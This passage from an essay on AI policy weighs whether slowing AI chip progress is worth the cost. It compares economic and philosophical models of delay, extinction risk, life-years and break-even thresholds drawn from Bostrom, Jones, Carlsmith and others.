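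People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years left. Let *x* be the probability that superintelligence kills everyone. Building it immediately raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below 97%.

That calculation compares building superintelligence now with never building it, whereas a slowdown only postpones it. Bostrom therefore also works out the best length of delay, *t*, when safety research steadily lowers the risk:

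*t* = (1 ÷ *r*) × ln[*p* × (*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*) ÷ (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)]

Here *p* is the risk today and *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces it. Bostrom sets the yearly death rate at 1/40 before superintelligence (*m*<sub>0</sub>) and 1/1,400 after it (*m*<sub>1</sub>). If the number in square brackets is 1 or less, any delay shortens people's expected lives. The table applies the formula to several cases.

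| Risk today | Research removes 1% of the remaining risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No delay | No delay | 1.6 years | 1.0 years |
| 20% | No delay | 0.7 years | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

A short delay is enough if safety research is very fast, but if it is very slow, waiting usually gains too little to justify the deaths that occur during the delay.

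These results depend heavily on the death rate. Bostrom uses 1/40, or 2.5% a year, the constant rate at which people would live another 40 years on average. But only about 0.73% of people die each year. With that figure, the best delay for a 10% risk and 10% yearly safety progress rises from zero to about five years. For a 20% risk, it rises from eight months to nearly 12 years. The lower rate is more accurate for short delays than for long ones, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they get older. Even so, Bostrom's model probably overstates the harm of waiting considerably.

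In Bostrom's model, the best delay is longer if people care less about the distant future, and shorter if superintelligence would make life much better as well as longer. It is also shorter if policy gives extra weight to people who are badly off, since the old, sick and poor have less to lose and less time to wait. Effective treatments for ageing would greatly reduce the risk of dying while waiting. If people expected age-related decline to slow by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for safer AI at a lower risk of death than ten years of waiting carries today.

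His advice on timing is less favourable to slowing chip progress. He expects safety research to be most productive just after developers have an AI capable of becoming superintelligent, when researchers can study the actual system and use it to help them. He therefore favours reaching that point quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A freeze on chip research would delay reaching that point, though a limit on compute could still lengthen the final stage, as it did in the AI Futures Project's model.

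Bostrom's way of adding up life-years also leads to a conclusion few people would accept. He notes that the risk in his model can stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. By his first calculation, it would then be worth killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, because 3% of 1,400 is 42. Most people think it matters who bears a risk and whether they agreed to it, and a total of years lived reflects neither.

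Individuals may also disagree with the model's conclusions about their own interests. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström finds the paper's support for faster AI abhorrent in present circumstances. The model implies that he should be relatively impatient because, at 58, he is older than most people, but he fears AI will kill him before he is 65.

### If future generations count

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued for putting safety far ahead of speed. A civilisation spread across many galaxies could support an enormous number of people, so each year of delay loses a great many possible lives. But if the future could last a billion years, a one-year delay loses only about a billionth of its value. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of about ten million years.

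On that valuation alone, a one-year slowdown would have to cut AI risk by only 0.0000001 percentage points to be worthwhile. The threshold is much higher because something other than AI could destroy civilisation during the delay. If other existential risks total 0.1% a year, and safe superintelligence would end them, a one-year delay would have to cut AI risk by roughly 0.1 percentage points.

That is close to the 0.15 points in the example that counted only present lives, so counting future lives as well doesn't make the threshold negligible. Its main effect is that other existential risks replace ordinary deaths as the most important cost of waiting. It also makes a loss of $10 trillion almost irrelevant, unless the lost wealth would have made civilisation safer.

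In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) studied how long humanity should wait before deploying AGI. Roughly, it should wait as long as another year reduces AI risk by more than it adds in other existential risks. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a remaining AI risk of a few percent. People who care only about their own survival should accept even larger risks, because they may die of something else while they wait. Better safety techniques could therefore lead selfish developers to build AI sooner, while the risk is still higher than humanity as a whole should accept.

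### How much risk faster growth is worth

Economists have also studied how much extinction risk people should accept in return for getting richer. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. People should keep using it until:

value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk

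The right-hand side is 10. The left-hand side is about 6 in the United States today, because a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year. Life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people get richer, so at some point they should stop.

When people should stop using the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing (log utility), they should use it for 40 years. They would then be 55 times richer if they survived, but would have faced a one-in-three chance of extinction. If wellbeing has an upper limit, as many economists assume, they might stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and would have taken a 4% risk of extinction. If the AI carries a 2% risk each year instead of 1%, they should never turn it on.

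In Jones's second model, the risk of extinction arises only once, when people start using the AI. The AI might also halve the death rate. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth taking. "Unlimited wealth" means AI makes everyone infinitely rich at once.

| How fast extra consumption loses value | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Unlimited wealth | Unlimited wealth and longer lives |
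|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (almost log utility) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| Faster (risk aversion of 2) | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| Faster still (risk aversion of 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Under the assumptions in the bottom two rows, even infinite wealth isn't worth a large risk of extinction, because there is a limit to how much wealth can improve people's lives. Longer lives make a much greater difference to how much risk is worth taking, because extra years don't lose their value in the same way.

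Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the highest acceptable risk of extinction. With a risk aversion of 2 and unlimited wealth, it lowers this limit from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't lengthen lives, because extinction would destroy more. If AI does lengthen lives, it raises the limit from 30% to 91%, because future generations would also live longer. Jones gives a simpler version of this reasoning. If the number of births stays the same, doubling every lifespan eventually doubles the population, so someone who simply adds up wellbeing would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction to achieve it.

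These figures are a poor argument against slowing chips, because they compare using AI immediately with never using it. Someone who could get the same longer lives ten years later at a much lower risk would probably wait. Jones acknowledges that delay may be best while safety research is still reducing the danger. He treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, though many people think extinction is worse.

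In *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model to allow for pauses. In August 2025 he reported that a coding error had made his program miss better solutions, and that some pauses were worthwhile when he corrected the code.

### Passing through the dangerous period faster

Some economists think faster progress could make civilisation safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, consider a "time of perils", when people know how to destroy civilisation but don't yet know how to protect it well. If the danger each year depends only on how advanced technology is, faster progress shortens that period.

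Suppose the dangerous period has a 0.5% existential risk each year and would last 40 years at the present pace of technological progress. Civilisation has an 82% chance of surviving it. That chance rises to 90% if progress is twice as fast and the period lasts 20 years, and falls to 67% if progress is half as fast and the period lasts 80 years. If technology stops improving during the period and the annual risk never falls, a catastrophe is eventually certain.

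Growth can also make people more willing to pay for safety. Richer people lose less by giving up some consumption, and they have a better future to protect. In the model, they therefore spend a larger share of their income on reducing the danger, and even more if they expect fast growth to continue.

This reasoning assumes that society chooses the best safety policy at every stage. If safety measures instead improve on a fixed timetable, faster technological progress can raise the risk. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, acceleration makes an eventual catastrophe certain. AI safety seems closer to a fixed timetable than to ideal regulation, because safety research takes time and governments take years to agree on laws.

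The result also changes if the danger comes from developing a technology rather than from having it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of building an AI whose effects are unknown and immediate, the main danger that slower chips are supposed to reduce. In their model, the yearly risk depends on the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. Halving the speed doubles the number of years that the same progress takes. If ζ is 1, it also halves the yearly risk, so the total risk stays roughly the same. If ζ is 2, the yearly risk falls to a quarter and the total to about half.

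Nobody knows what ζ is for AI, but it is probably above 1 if researchers need time to learn from one AI system before somebody builds the next. The model is a strong argument against freezing all technology forever, but a much weaker one against slowing AI for a few years, since five extra years at a 0.1% yearly risk add only about half a percentage point of risk.

### Waiting to see whether a technology is dangerous

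*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) makes a case for slow adoption. In its model, each industry can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may turn out to be disastrous. If a disaster happens, some industries can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that the technology is safe.

In the main example, people initially see a 20% chance that a disaster will happen, and any disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. Their estimate falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. Half of the industries using the new technology cannot switch back after a disaster. The best policy is to introduce the technology very gradually, starting where it could do the least damage. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, every industry adopts the new one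 after about 40 years.

If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. In this model, a more capable technology also does more damage when it goes wrong, so greater benefits don't necessarily justify faster adoption. A short delay loses little of the enormous long-run gain, while a disaster could be very expensive.

The model depends on the assumptions that people can't fully undo a mistake and that they learn about the danger even if nobody uses the technology. The second assumption is doubtful for AI. Researchers have learned a lot from watching how people use AI models and how the models misbehave. If people stopped building better AI, they might learn little about the dangers of the next generation. Acemoglu and Lensman mention that early use could either increase the danger or help people learn, but leave the question for later work.

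Their model supports limiting how people use AI more than it supports slowing hardware progress. In it, companies adopt AI too quickly because they don't pay for all the harm it might cause. Taxes that differ between industries can correct this, and so can temporary bans on the most dangerous uses. A single tax on all industries can fail because the most profitable uses may also be the most dangerous. Slowing hardware progress has a similar weakness, since it makes computing more expensive for hospitals as well as for reckless AI projects.

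### Carlsmith's case for restraint

One of the strongest recent arguments for slowing AI comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) points out that making AI safe might take longer than companies racing each other would allow. He argues that anyone who accepts this but rejects a slowdown in all circumstances has in effect decided that if humanity needs one to survive, "then our plan is to die". He wants governments to "build the brakes" now, so that they can slow AI if the evidence becomes more worrying.

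Carlsmith estimates that each year of delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He uses an individual death rate of 0.75% a year and an existential risk of 0.1% a year from causes other than AI, and assumes that safe superintelligence would eliminate both. He thinks safety research could easily meet this standard for a few years, though maybe not for decades.

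A simple example shows why the first years of delay are the most valuable. Suppose AI carries a 10% risk and each year of research removes a tenth of what remains. The first year cuts the risk by 1 percentage point, the tenth by 0.39 points and the twenty-fifth by 0.08. If a year of delay has to cut the risk by at least 0.75 points to be worthwhile, people should wait three years, but if 0.15 points is enough, they should wait 19.

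Carlsmith thinks some supporters of restraint ignore this arithmetic. They suggest a 1% risk is enough to justify stopping, without asking how quickly safety research would lower the risk, or they want to wait for a formal proof that AI is safe, even though waiting has its own risks. He also considers it a glaring moral omission to leave future people out of the calculation, as Bostrom's 2026 paper does.

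Carlsmith expects a good international agreement to last at least a few years but doubts that it would last decades, because a secret project could catch up with a paused leader. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a project with a tenth of the leader's compute could catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half.

Someone would also have to decide when AI development could safely continue. Within one country, a regulator could examine each company's evidence without revealing that company's methods to competitors. An international body would need inspectors whom the United States and China both trusted not to leak either country's most valuable discoveries. Sharing the discoveries openly would avoid this problem, but the leading country would lose its advantage.

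Carlsmith worries most that international restraint could concentrate power, especially if one country enforced it with overwhelming military strength. He also worries that democracies could lose their lead to authoritarian governments, and he thinks advocates of AI safety have been too quick to dismiss this. He still concludes that the world should try hard to gain the ability to slow down, because even limited success could help a lot.

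Carlsmith notes that AI's dependence on a few chipmakers makes this ability more realistic. But he wants restraint that governments can tighten or relax as they learn more. Limits on training and on the use of existing chips can be adjusted in this way, but a freeze on chip research takes effect and reverses too slowly.

### Why a low threshold is not enough

The break-even test, which makes a slowdown look easy to justify, assumes that the slowdown reduces the risk. Suppose there is a 60% chance that slower chips cut the risk by 0.5 points and a 40% chance that they raise it by 0.5 points, perhaps by provoking a conflict or helping a reckless developer catch up. The expected cut is then only 0.1 points, which is too small to break even in either of the original examples. If the chance of helping is 70%, the expected cut is 0.2 points, which is enough in both.

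Nobody can predict the politics of a chip limit accurately enough to distinguish those two cases, which makes Branwen's point about mistakes in arguments more important. A threshold of 0.12 points is small compared with the possible benefit, but also small compared with the errors people could make in estimating that benefit.

A slowdown also has to be worth its cost once cheaper alternatives are in place. Suppose a cap on research compute costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk by 0.5 percentage points. Slowing chip progress as well costs another $10 trillion and cuts the risk by a further 0.05 points. Together, the two policies easily pass the test. But adding the chip slowdown fails it, because at $1 million a life, an extra $10 trillion is justified only if it cuts the risk by at least another 0.12 points. This comparison matters because Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap on capability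 research could delay an intelligence explosion by about a year.

Governments could also spend money on safety directly. Jones ends his paper by asking whether they should tax GPUs, the chips that do most AI work, and use the revenue for safety research. In his model, society should spend nothing on safety if spending reduces the risk too little, and the same standard should apply to a chip slowdown.

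### Whether the argument condemns all progress

If a cut of 0.12 points can justify a loss of $10 trillion, the same reasoning might justify slowing much more than chips. Electricity, mathematics and economic growth all help people build AI, so someone who thinks AI is dangerous enough might have to support holding back nearly all science until AI is safe. Technological progress has done so much to reduce poverty and disease that many people would take this conclusion as evidence that the argument is mistaken.

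One answer is that a general slowdown costs far more than a chip slowdown for each year it delays AI. World output is about $120 trillion and grows at 3% a year. If the economy permanently fell one year behind where it would have been, the loss would be $3.6 trillion every year, or more than $100 trillion over 30 years. If each life is valued at $1 million, the slowdown would have to reduce existential risk by about 1.3 percentage points to justify that loss, more than ten times the reduction needed to justify the $10 trillion chip slowdown.

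A general slowdown would also hold back work that makes AI safer. Supporters of differential technological development, the subject of Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), would slow only technologies that advance danger much more than safety. This position weakens the case for slowing every kind of chip, because researchers also use computers to develop vaccines and test AI systems.

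General progress could reduce the danger from AI. Wealthier and better-informed societies might find it easier to agree not to build a dangerous system, and an enforceable agreement would keep the risk low however advanced other technologies became. If general progress lowers existential risk by even 0.12 points, then by the break-even test it would be worth paying $10 trillion to speed it up.

The problem is worse for someone who gives full weight to billions of years of future generations. Almost any policy might change the probability of extinction by one in a billion, and nobody can tell in which direction. The size of the future is a good reason to care about existential risk, but a case for a particular policy still needs evidence that the policy lowers that risk. This evidence is hardest to find for a freeze on all chip research, which affects every field that uses computers. A cap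 on AI chips is more directly connected to the danger, so it is less open to the objection that the same reasoning would condemn all progress.
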